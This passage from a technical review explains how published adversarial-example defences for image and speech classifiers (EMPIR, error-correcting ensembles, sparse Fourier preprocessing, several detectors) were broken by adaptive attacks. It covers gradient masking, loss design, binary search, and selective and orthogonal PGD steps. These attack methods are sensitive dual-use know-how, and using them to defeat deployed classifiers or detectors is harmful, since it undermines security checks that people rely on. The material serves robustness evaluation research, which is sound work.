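$$p_k = \frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\,0)}{\sum_j \max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_j,\,0)}.$$

Verma and Swami reported 57.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for an adversarially trained network. Accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero as they increased the perturbation budget, and they took this as crucial evidence against gradient masking.

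Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot, because accuracy was still almost 40% at a budget of 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. No classifier with ten classes can then score above 10%, as Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. The attack must have been failing, so Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reason in the code.

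The code applied tanh, an S-shaped function, to the networks' outputs, took the logarithm, applied softmax, and then took another logarithm for the cross-entropy loss. Softmax begins by exponentiating, so mathematically it undoes the first logarithm, but in practice each step can damage the gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, and its gradient becomes zero. The logarithm's gradient becomes enormous as its input approaches zero. The orthogonal codewords make this worse, because an image that matches its own codeword perfectly has a match of exactly 0 with every other class.

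None of these layers is needed to measure how well the outputs match a codeword. Tramèr and colleagues removed the S-shaped function and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy fell below 20% at a budget of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points, and counted an image as broken if any step of any run succeeded. This brought accuracy below 5%, but it took up to 45 runs of 100 steps per image. Most of the drop came from removing the layers and changing the loss, which needed no extra runs.

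This result does not rule out error-correcting codes in general. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested redesigned versions against adaptive attacks and found them more robust than regular ensembles. This is a fairly weak comparison, since they also note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to such attacks.

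### EMPIR

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) takes a majority vote among three networks. One stores its numbers in the usual 32 bits, and the other two round theirs to between two and four bits. A two-bit activation can take only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a small change to the image may disappear in the rounding. Earlier work had found low-precision networks more robust but less accurate, so the full-precision network was included to restore accuracy.

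Neither rounding nor voting has a useful gradient. Sen and colleagues approximated the gradient of the rounding and, for the vote, averaged the gradients of the networks that had voted for the winning class. The attack therefore did nothing to keep a network on a wrong label while it changed the input to fool the others. On CIFAR-10, 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 13.55% at a budget of 0.1.

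Tramèr and colleagues replaced the vote with a simpler average of the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of that average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% with less than a third of the original budget.

They knew that this objective was inconsistent, meaning that a better value doesn't always mean a stronger attack. Two invented cases with only two classes show why:

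| Probability of the wrong class in each network | Average | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.38 | Wrong class |
| 0.95, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.62 | True class |

The first image fools the defence even though its average favours the true class. The second image has a better average for the attacker but does not fool the defence. An attack that optimises the average could therefore move from the first image to the second and lose a successful adversarial example.

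Even so, Tramèr and colleagues were surprised that the attack worked on almost every image. A likely reason is that the three networks had the same architecture and learned the same task, so changes that fooled one often fooled the others. When all three agree, the average and the vote give the same label. It was reasonable to try the simple objective first because it took little effort and they could check the result against the real vote. If it had failed, the mismatch between the average and the vote would have been an obvious thing to fix. They left open whether a better objective could remove the last 1.5%.

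### Whether to attack the whole defence or part of it

Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to attack the full defence where possible, but also to target only its important parts. The two pieces of advice mostly apply to different parts of the defence. If a step changes the image before the classifier receives it, every later calculation depends on that step, and an attack that leaves it out follows the gradient of a different function. An attack can often leave out a term that the defence adds to the scores near the end, or a layer that only rescales them, if the label hardly depends on it.

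The sparse Fourier defence shows why preprocessing belongs in the attack. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, considered an attacker who can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Their defence relies on the fact that a few frequency components are enough to describe most photographs approximately, which is also how JPEG compression works. It keeps two estimates, one of the clean image and one of the attacker's changes, and repeats two steps:

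1. Subtract the estimated changes from the input, and keep only the $k$ largest frequency components of what remains.
2. Subtract the estimated clean image from the input, and treat the $t$ largest pixel differences as the attacker's changes.

A network trained on compressed images then classifies the result. In one experiment, the Carlini-Wagner attack for this threat model reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 0%, and the defence restored it to 85.7%. But the attack targeted the network without the preprocessing. Bafna and colleagues proved that the recovered image would be close to a compressed version of the original, but this does not guarantee that the network will label it correctly. They recognised that someone might design an attack that accounts for the preprocessing, but thought it unclear how, because they considered the defence non-differentiable.

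Gradients pass easily through a step that keeps only the largest components, because it multiplies each component by either 1 or 0 and the gradient flows through those that remain. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the preprocessing in software that computes gradients automatically, placed it in front of the network, and ran the same kind of attack on the combination. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network in earlier work. They didn't need to work out which part of the preprocessing mattered, because including all of it was enough.

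Even when a gradient through the whole defence exists, it can be useless. k-Winners-Take-All, another of the thirteen defences, keeps only the largest activations in every layer. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations survive, so the loss changes abruptly and each gradient is valid only in a very small region. Tramèr and colleagues therefore smoothed the loss by averaging the gradients from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. Their attack reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for the standard model and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

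An attack on one defence may need both exact and approximate gradients. Carlini describes a 2024 defence whose evaluation used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the preprocessing. When he changed one line to use the real gradient instead, accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then added a rounding step that the paper had not described. The attack failed because it used the real gradient of the rounding, and Carlini broke the new version by changing one line to approximate it. An evaluator should therefore normally use the exact gradient of each preprocessing step and approximate only the steps whose gradients are useless.

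### Confirming the attack on the original

A simplified copy may behave differently from the real defence, especially on attacked images. In the error-correcting ensemble, for example, tanh limits the influence of each digit, and a copy without tanh removes that limit. Suppose a class has a codeword of eight +1s, and the networks' raw outputs are seven 3s and one −30. The outputs add up to −9, so the copy rejects the class. After tanh they add up to about 6 out of a possible 8, so the original defence still chooses it. An attack could therefore fool the copy, but not the defence, by pushing one output to an extreme.

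An attack therefore counts only if it succeeds against the original defence. The evaluator should run the final images through the designers' code, with its usual randomness and any detector switched on.

If an attack fools the simplified copy but not the original defence, the evaluator can run the same image through both and compare the intermediate values. The first substantial difference is likely to show which part to put back. If the attack also fails on the copy, the simplification is probably not the main problem, and the evaluator should check the objective and the optimiser before adding anything.

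## Why adding loss terms together goes wrong

Without a detector, the attacker has to get the wrong label while keeping the image within the budget, and only the first condition is hard to meet. The images within the budget form a simple convex set, so PGD can enforce the limit by projection and use its whole objective to get the wrong label. A detector adds a condition that, like the label, depends on the image in a complicated, nonlinear way, and there is no simple projection onto the set of images that pass. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) points out that the attacker can make one of the two nonlinear conditions the objective but still has to meet the other.

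The usual answer is to add them together and solve

$$\text{minimise}_{x' \in B}\;\; L_f(x') + \lambda\, g(x').$$

Here $B$ is the set of images within the budget, $L_f$ is a classification loss that falls as the image moves towards a wrong label, and $g$ is the detector's score minus its threshold, so the image passes the detector when $g$ is negative. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of evading the detector.

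The Carlini-Wagner attack also uses a weighted sum, but a poor weight does less harm there. When Carlini and Wagner varied the weight $c$ from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, though with larger changes than necessary. An attacker facing a detector can't rely on a large weight, because too much emphasis on either condition can mean failing the other.

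### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the attacker can change only one number, $d$, which starts at 0 and must stay between −1 and 1. The classifier loss is $0.2 - d$ and the detector score is $d - 0.6$. Both must be negative, so any $d$ between 0.2 and 0.6 is a successful attack. The weighted sum is

$$(0.2 - d) + \lambda(d - 0.6) = (0.2 - 0.6\lambda) + (\lambda - 1)\,d.$$

This is a straight line in $d$, so unless it is flat, its lowest point is at one end of the range:

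| Weight $\lambda$ | Best $d$ | Classifier loss | Detector score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.4 | Wrong label, but detected |
| Exactly 1 | All equal | – | – | No gradient, so $d$ stays at 0 |
| Above 1 | −1 | 1.2 | −1.6 | Undetected, but correct label |

Inputs in a fifth of the allowed range would fool both the classifier and the detector, but no weighting of the loss terms leads the attack to them. Someone who tried a thousand weights would see only a trade-off between changing the label and evading the detector, much like the one Li and colleagues reported for the deep Bayes classifier.

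The attack might still succeed by accident. With a weight of 0.5 and steps of 0.1, $d$ passes through the successful range on its way to 1, and an attacker who tested every step would find a successful value. But an image has thousands of pixel values, so the path can easily miss the successful region.

A better fix is to clip each term at zero:

$$\max(0,\; 0.2 - d) + \lambda \max(0,\; d - 0.6).$$

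For any positive weight, this sum is zero between 0.2 and 0.6 and positive everywhere else. If the attack starts at $d = 0$, only the classifier term is active, and it pushes $d$ up to 0.2. If the attack starts at $d = 1$, only the detector term is active, and it pushes $d$ down to 0.6. The weight no longer affects where the attack ends, because the two terms are never active together. In practice, the attacker would set each cut-off slightly inside the successful range so that the attack doesn't stop exactly on a boundary.

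### Why clipping does not cure real networks

In a real network, both clipped terms can be positive at once. Bryniarski and colleagues say the gradients of the classifier and the detector often point in nearly opposite directions. The attack can then reach a local minimum, where every small change that helps with one condition hurts the other at least as much. A successful image may exist further away, but the gradient does not lead to it.

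The best weight can also change during the search. Suppose the route to a successful image starts with a stretch where each unit of movement lowers the classifier loss by 1 and raises the detector score by 3. Gradient descent will cross it only if the weight $\lambda$ is below 1/3. On a later stretch, each unit raises the classifier loss by 1 and lowers the detector score by 2, so $\lambda$ must be above 1/2. No fixed weight lets gradient descent cross both stretches. Bryniarski and colleagues conclude that the attacker may have to change the weight while working on a single image.

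Carlini and Wagner had already run into this problem when they compared attack objectives. One candidate was $\max(0,\, 0.5 - p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class, so the loss is clipped to zero once that probability reaches one half. While the classifier is confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes to the image. For losses of this kind, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times larger. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. In their average case on handwritten digits, this objective found an adversarial example for only 55% to 71% of images, depending on how they kept pixel values valid. The clipped difference between logits, whose gradient is much steadier, succeeded on every image.

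Clipping is still worth doing because it removes one cause of failure and has no downside, but it doesn't ensure that gradient descent can reach a point where both terms are zero.

### Perturbation waste

Bryniarski and colleagues give a name to what happens at the two ends of the one-dimensional example. Suppose an image $x'$ must satisfy $c_1(x') \leq 0$ and $c_2(x') \leq 0$. The attack has perturbation waste if, for some margin $\alpha > 0$,

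$$c_1(x') < -\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad c_2(x') > 0,$$

or the same with the two conditions exchanged. In other words, the attack has gone well past what one condition requires while the other is still unmet. At $d = 1$, the classifier loss is 0.8 below what it needs to be and the detector score is 0.4 too high. Giving back some of the first would have fixed the second.

An attack can also optimise a term that has no effect on the defence's decision. In one version of the defence that uses adversarially trained detectors, an ordinary classifier chooses the label and a separate detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The original adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. If the classifier chose "truck", the attack might therefore raise the score of the "ship" detector, which did not affect the outcome.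 Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time, using only that class's detector. This reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Consistency and difficulty of optimisation

An attack objective is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. At a minimum, any input that achieves the best possible value should be a successful attack whenever one exists. Otherwise, the attack can fail even with a perfect optimiser.

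Another version of the same defence drops the ordinary classifier and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack on this version maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 4 and the best wrong class scores 1. If the attack raises every score by 10, these become 14 and 11. The objective rises from 1 to 11, but the label does not change and the detector is more confident in it. Even a perfect optimiser could return this image, so the objective is inconsistent.

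Even a consistent objective can be hard to optimise. An objective that equals 0 for a successful attack and 1 for a failed one is consistent, but it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image against two small CIFAR-10 networks when its objective used logits. Objectives that used probabilities or cross-entropy had the same goal, but with them the attack failed on images whose cross-entropy was zero, because the gradient gave no useful direction.

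The unclipped sum in the one-dimensional example has the opposite fault. It is a straight line, so it is easy to minimise, but its minimum is a failed attack. More steps, new starting points or a better optimiser may help when an objective is hard to optimise, but with an inconsistent objective like this one they may only make the attack converge more reliably to a point where it fails.

An evaluator can check for inconsistency by recording the objective's value at every step and whether the attack succeeded. If some failed versions of an image have better values than successful versions of the same image, the objective is inconsistent. If the attack never succeeds, the evaluator can raise the budget until it does, then make the same comparison.

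By this test, even the clipped sum is not fully consistent for real networks. A value of zero means success, but 0.1 isn't necessarily closer to success than 0.2. An attack with an inconsistent objective can still succeed, as the attack on EMPIR showed, but an evaluator shouldn't treat its failure as evidence of robustness.

### Imbalanced gradients

Two terms can interfere with each other even without a detector. The margin loss, $z_{\max} - z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class logit, is consistent. But its gradient is the sum of the gradients of $z_{\max}$ and $-z_y$, and one may be much larger than the other. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is named after cases where the larger gradient pushes the attack in a poor direction.

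Their simplest example has one input value, which starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. Suppose that at the start, moving right lowers $z_{\max}$ at a rate of 1 and raises $-z_y$ at a rate of 3 (the rates are invented). The margin loss, which is the sum of the two, rises at a rate of 2, so the attack moves right and ends at +2, where the label is still correct. The only adversarial examples are on the left, where the wrong class's logit keeps rising, so an attack on $z_{\max}$ alone would have found them.

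With images, the imbalance can differ from pixel to pixel. Ma and colleagues measure it over the pixel values where the two gradients have opposite signs. They split these into a group where $z_{\max}$ has the larger gradient and a group where $-z_y$ does, and add up the absolute size of the combined gradient in each group. If the totals are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the gradient imbalance ratio is

$$\max\Big(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\Big).$$

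A ratio near 1 means neither term dominates. Some defences had much higher ratios than an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training.

To get round the imbalance, they designed an attack called Margin Decomposition. It spends its first 20 steps on just one of the two terms and the next 80 on the full margin loss, and it switches to the other term at each restart. They tested 17 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On six of them, the new attack lowered accuracy by more than 2 points compared with the best earlier untargeted attack. The gap to ordinary PGD was far larger for some models:

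| Training method | PGD | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

The top four methods under PGD are all worse than standard adversarial training, though PGD makes them look much better. AutoAttack reveals this too, and combining Margin Decomposition with other attacks changed AutoAttack's figures by at most 0.4 points. Margin Decomposition therefore adds little for a defence that AutoAttack can handle. AutoAttack can't handle many defences with a detector, so their evaluators need to look for imbalance themselves.

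Ma and colleagues traced part of the problem to label smoothing, which trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class. This tends to even out the wrong-class logits and shrink their gradients, so $-z_y$ dominates. An ordinary network with label smoothing had 10.86% accuracy under PGD and 0% under Margin Decomposition. For an adversarially trained network, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition hardly changed (44.70% without smoothing, 44.54% with it).

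The usual checks for gradient masking did not reveal the problem. On the four badly affected models, PGD beat a one-step attack and a transfer attack, and it succeeded on every image when the budget was unlimited. For each model, Ma and colleagues also tried 100,000 random changes to each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and none worked. Against adversarial interpolation, even 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%.

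Estimating the slope of the loss from the model's outputs, instead of computing gradients directly, did not help either, because the problem is in the slope itself. SPSA, an attack that works this way, succeeded on 24.8% of images for the adversarial interpolation model, and on 40.3% when it used the two-stage losses.

A sum of classifier and detector terms is likely to be even less balanced, since the terms come from different functions and can have very different scales. With $\ell_\infty$ PGD, wherever the two gradients have opposite signs, the larger one determines the direction in which the pixel value changes. The smaller term may then have almost no influence, even though its condition is still unmet.

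### Four loss terms and one weight

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector based on two properties of natural images. Random noise rarely changes their label, but a gradient attack can change it in a few steps. An adversarial image just over the decision boundary should fail the noise check, while one deep inside the wrong class should pass that check but need too many gradient steps to change its label.

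For an image $x$ with class probabilities $h(x)$, the detector computes three numbers:

- the change in the probabilities when it adds noise, $\lVert h(x) - h(x+\varepsilon)\rVert_1$
- the number of gradient steps needed to reach a chosen other class
- the number of gradient steps needed to reach any other class.

It rejects the image if any of them is above its threshold. The attacker can't differentiate a count of steps, so Yu and colleagues used a substitute in their adaptive attack. They minimised

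$$\lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4.$$

| Term | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| $L_1$ | The classifier gives the attacker's target label |
| $L_2$ | Noise changes the probabilities less |
| $L_3$ | One gradient step towards another class nearly reaches it, averaged over the other classes |
| $L_4$ | One gradient step away from the target class leaves it |

Yu and colleagues designed parts of the attack carefully. For example, the cross-entropy version aimed for the original image's probabilities with the true and target classes swapped, which avoids extreme confidence. But only one of the four loss terms had its own weight, $\lambda$, which they set to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10 to make sure that nearly every image got the wrong label. The other three terms had equal weights, whatever their scales.

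At a budget of 0.1, about six times the usual one for ImageNet, the detector caught at least 49% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 20%. Yu and colleagues also tested the separate checks, each with its own threshold for the same false positive rate. These are the ImageNet detection rates for the version with cross-entropy:

| Attack's learning rate | Noise check alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | Full detector |
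|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

They concluded that the criteria were "mutually exclusive", so that improving one would harm the other. That can't be true of all images, since most natural images pass both. It might be true of misclassified images within the budget, but the table is poor evidence for this because the learning rate determined which check detected the attack. The learning rate is a setting of the optimiser and doesn't affect which images exist, so its influence on the results suggests that the summed loss was hard to optimise.

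Another of their experiments supports this. They removed $L_3$ and $L_4$, the terms meant to evade the step counts, which make up half of the detector, and kept $L_1 + L_2$. With the margin loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught 60.1% of the four-term attacks but only 30.4% of the two-term ones. The result reversed with cross-entropy (37.8% with four terms and 63.2% with two), and removing the terms also changed the weight on $L_1$. Still, adding terms that properly represented the detector should not have doubled the detection rate with the margin loss.

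Tramèr and colleagues suspected that $L_1$ dominated the sum and that the other terms had little effect. $L_3$ and $L_4$ contain a gradient, so an exact attack needs second derivatives. Yu and colleagues used the BPDA approximation instead, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that this works only for functions that are already almost differentiable.

The approximation was probably not the main fault, though. When Yu and colleagues repeated the attack with exact gradients, the lowest detection rate at a 20% false positive rate was 53.6%, compared with 49.0% for the approximation. The more basic problem was that both versions simulated one step in place of a search of up to 200 steps towards a chosen class. An image that needed three steps might pass the detector comfortably and still have a high value of $L_3$, so the attack would keep using its budget to lower $L_3$ when the image already passed.

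### The missing sign step

Tramèr and colleagues also noticed an odd result when the attacker didn't know about the detector. With a false positive rate of 10%, the attack got past the detector 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 32% of the time with the margin loss, though those two losses usually give results within a few points of each other.

The gap arose because this implementation of PGD left out the sign function and used the gradient itself, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or smaller when the classifier is confident and close to 1 when it is unsure. The margin loss gradient usually varies by no more than a factor of ten.

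The detector's step counts had the same flaw, and it was arguably worse there. The defence used the number of steps to measure distance to the decision boundary, but a confident image could need many steps just because its gradient was tiny. On ImageNet, the search for any other class allowed 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.2. If the gradient stayed at $10^{-5}$, all 1,000 steps would move the image by only 0.002. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that natural images often took so many steps that this check caught none of the targeted attacks. They told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign of the gradient on purpose, but Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably have worked better with it.

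### A binary search instead of a sum

The successful attack doesn't combine any loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues first ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD, with the sign, to get a confident adversarial example $x'$. They then looked at the images on the straight line between it and the original $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\,x, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

If $x'$ is within the budget, so are all of these images. Images near $x'$ keep their label under noise but are too far from the decision boundary. Images just over the boundary are close enough to it, but noise easily changes their label. There is often an image in between that passes both checks.

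They began by testing 1,000 values of $\alpha$. This took several minutes per image, because every test runs the detector's own gradient attack. It also sometimes missed a solution, because the right value could be below 0.0001. A binary search was faster and more precise:

1. Test the image halfway between the current lower and upper limits, which start at 0 and 1.
2. If it resists noise but takes too many steps to leave its class, lower $\alpha$ to move it towards the boundary.
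3. If it takes few enough steps but fails the noise check, raise $\alpha$ to move it deeper into the wrong class.
4. If it passes both checks with a wrong label, stop.
5. If it fails both, generate a new $x'$ and start again.

The paper prints the updates in steps 2 and 3 the other way round, which would move the image in the wrong direction. An implementation also has to check the label each time, because the original image may pass both checks.

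This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a detection rate of 0%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 1%, again with no detections. These results disprove Yu and colleagues' claim that an attacker could not satisfy both criteria in their original setting. The attack used the original budget of 0.1, so the results don't show how the defence would do at 8/255.

The search needs no weight and no gradient through the detector. Each failed check shows which way to move, so two conflicting conditions guide the search instead of producing gradients that cancel. The search is also easy to debug. When the 1,000-point search failed, Tramèr and colleagues could try a finer grid and see that the spacing was the cause, whereas a failed run of the four-term attack could have had many causes.

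### The speech-recognition detector

A sum of losses can also work well if its terms support each other. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a detector that compares the transcript of a recording's opening part with the transcript of the whole recording. It is meant to catch attackers who alter speech so that the system transcribes a phrase they chose. For ordinary speech, the opening part's transcript should nearly match the start of the full one. The attacker's change is designed for the whole recording, so it may not work when the recording is cut short.

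Yang and colleagues measured the mismatch by counting word or character errors. On two speech datasets, they reported AUC scores of 0.930 and 0.936 against an existing attack. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. They also tried several adaptive attacks and concluded that the detector resisted them.

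One of those attacks was very close to what Tramèr and colleagues would have done themselves. It minimised

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 + \lambda\Big(L\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + L\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\,t_{\text{pre}}\big)\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the recording, $f$ gives the transcript, $t$ is the target phrase, and "pre" marks the opening part of the recording or phrase. The two transcription losses shared one weight, and Tramèr and colleagues had expected separate ones.

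Tramèr and colleagues were sure something was wrong with the evaluation because the attack had no limit on how much it could change the input and still didn't always succeed. They could not find the fault because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code, so they had to build their own version.

The attackers weighted the two transcription losses equally, planning to add a second weight only if they needed it, which they never did. They also removed the size of the change from the objective and instead kept the change within a limit, which they lowered each time the attack succeeded.

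Choosing the target for the opening part took more care. Suppose the target phrase is "open the door" and the system currently transcribes the whole recording as "hello there". If the opening part's target is the start of the current transcript, one loss pushes towards "hello" and the other towards "open", and they conflict until the full transcript is right. Tramèr and colleagues always used the start of the target phrase, cut to the length of the opening part's current transcript, so both losses push towards "open" from the beginning. It is unknown whether the original attack had this flaw.

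The new attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time, even though the detector chose the length of the opening part at random. The median change was 46 on a scale of 65,536 possible sound values, compared with 41 for the same speech recogniser without the detector. The attacker therefore had to make a change about 12% larger, which Tramèr and colleagues did not consider a significant improvement.

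## Attack objectives that avoid a weighted sum

The two losses in the speech attack supported each other, so equal weights were enough. When fooling the classifier conflicts with fooling the detector, an attacker can use an objective that needs no weight between them. Published re-evaluations have used several such objectives, each relying on assumptions that do not hold for some defences.

### Selective steps

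The attack by Bryniarski and colleagues lowers only one loss at each step. Until the classifier outputs the attacker's target label $t$, the attack descends along $\nabla L_f$, the gradient of the classification loss. It then descends along $\nabla g$, where $g$ is again the detector's score minus its threshold. If the label changes, the attack returns to $\nabla L_f$. The attack uses none of its budget to make the classifier more confident than necessary, and a large gradient from one network can't outweigh a small one from the other.

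The rule has no stopping point, so the attacker has to test the image after every step. In the one-dimensional example, any $d$ between 0.2 and 0.6 is a successful attack, and selective steps of 0.1 take $d$ from 0 to 0.3. The label is now wrong, so the next step lowers the detector's score, even though the input already passes the detector, and $d$ returns to 0.2. The attack then alternates between success at 0.3 and failure at 0.2, so someone who looked only at the final value might miss the success.

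This alternation becomes a serious problem if no image along the way meets both conditions, because each step against the detector may then undo the previous step against the classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured this conflict for its own detector on 1,000 attacked images. The median cosine between the direction that best promotes a wrong label and the direction that best evades one of the detector's two scores was −0.762, where −1 means exactly opposite. The cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images.

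Researchers also use the name "selective" for a slightly different attack. The formula in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) includes the classifier's loss while the classifier predicts the correct label, and the detector's loss while the detector rejects the image. While both are true, the attack uses an equally weighted sum of the two losses.

### Orthogonal steps

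Bryniarski and colleagues' other method tries to stop the attack from undoing its own progress. Before each step, it removes from the chosen gradient the component that lies along the other one. While the label is not yet $t$, the corrected gradient is

$$\nabla L_f - \frac{\nabla L_f \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla g.$$

Once the label is $t$, the two gradients swap places.

Suppose the classifier's gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the detector's is $(-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −2 and the squared length of the detector's gradient is 2, so the corrected gradient is $(3,1) + (-1,1) = (2,2)$. This is orthogonal to the detector's gradient, since $2\cdot(-1) + 2\cdot 1 = 0$. A small step of $-\eta$ times the original gradient would lower the classification loss by $10\eta$ and raise the detector's score by $2\eta$. The corrected step lowers the loss by $8\eta$ and leaves the detector's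 score almost unchanged.

The formula printed in the paper does not give this result. It subtracts $\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla L_f}\nabla g$, in the usual notation the component of the detector's gradient along the classifier's. In the example this is $(-0.6, -0.2)$, and subtracting it gives $(3.6, 1.2)$, a longer step in the original direction. The paper describes the step as orthogonal to $\nabla g$, so the formula above must be the intended one. Lapid and colleagues print the same projection. Anyone who implements the attack from either paper should check that the dot product of the step and $\nabla g$ is zero.

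Even the correct formula preserves the detector's score only for very small steps, because the detector's gradient changes as the image moves. Taking the sign of the corrected gradient, as $\ell_\infty$ PGD normally does, can also change the score. For example, if the original gradient is $(3,1)$ and the detector's gradient is $(1,2)$, the corrected gradient is $(2,-1)$, which is orthogonal to the detector's. Its sign vector, $(1,-1)$, is not orthogonal to the detector's gradient, so a step against it raises the detector's score. Clipping the image to the budget can have the same effect.

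Orthogonal steps also require gradients that are not close to parallel. At a cosine of −0.762, the corrected gradient keeps about 65% of its original length, but at −0.99 it keeps only 14%. In the one-dimensional example, the two gradients are exactly opposite, so the corrected gradient is zero and the attack never moves. Selective steps solve that example easily.

### Results on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken:

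- The Honeypot defence trains the classifier to respond to planted patterns that gradient attacks easily find. It rejects an image if the network's activations resemble those that the patterns produce.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier to tell clean images from attacked ones by the activations in the first.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a similar network that first applies a wavelet transform to the image.
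- The steganalysis detector uses statistics about neighbouring pixels, which researchers originally developed to find messages hidden in images.

All the attacks aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave that label and the detector accepted the image. At a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one for CIFAR-10, the success rates were:

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective, 5% false positives | Orthogonal, 5% false positives | Selective, 50% false positives | Orthogonal, 50% false positives |
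|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 54% |

With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, attacks using orthogonal steps succeeded every time against all four detectors. The designers of the Honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the attacks worked on their detectors.

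The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues did not attack the detector as published. The original code was in Matlab, so they wrote their own version, using the simpler of the original paper's two sets of pixel statistics and replacing its ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network. Their attack shows that these pixel statistics are not a reliable sign of an attack. They skipped selective steps because the detector could process only one image per second.

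Dense Layer Analysis is the clearest case where orthogonal steps, the more elaborate method, did worse than selective ones, with a success rate of 37.4% against 83%. The paper does not explain the gap. Strongly opposed gradients could have caused it, since little of either gradient remains once the attack removes the component along the other. Yun and colleagues' comparison of detectors lists 62.6% robust accuracy for this detector, instead of 17%, because they took only the orthogonal result.

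The table also has no weighted-sum attack, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from avoiding the sum. Results on Yun and colleagues' own detector provide a partial test. This detector checks whether a network's earlier features are consistent with its last ones, and whether the output stays stable under small learned transformations of the image. At 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, it kept 33.7% accuracy under orthogonal steps. An ordinary weighted sum reduced accuracy to 20.7%, 22.6% and 23.4% with detector weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The sum was therefore the stronger attack at each weight, even without counting an image as broken if any of the three weights worked.

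The orthogonal attack is still useful. It reduced the accuracy of BEYOND, a recent detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself, to 13.8% at 8/255. But if the attack fails against a defence, that is no better evidence of robustness than the failure of a weighted sum. All these attacks use the same two gradients, so an evaluator can run them all with little extra programming and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage applying their method blindly to new defences.

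### Staged objectives with a fixed target

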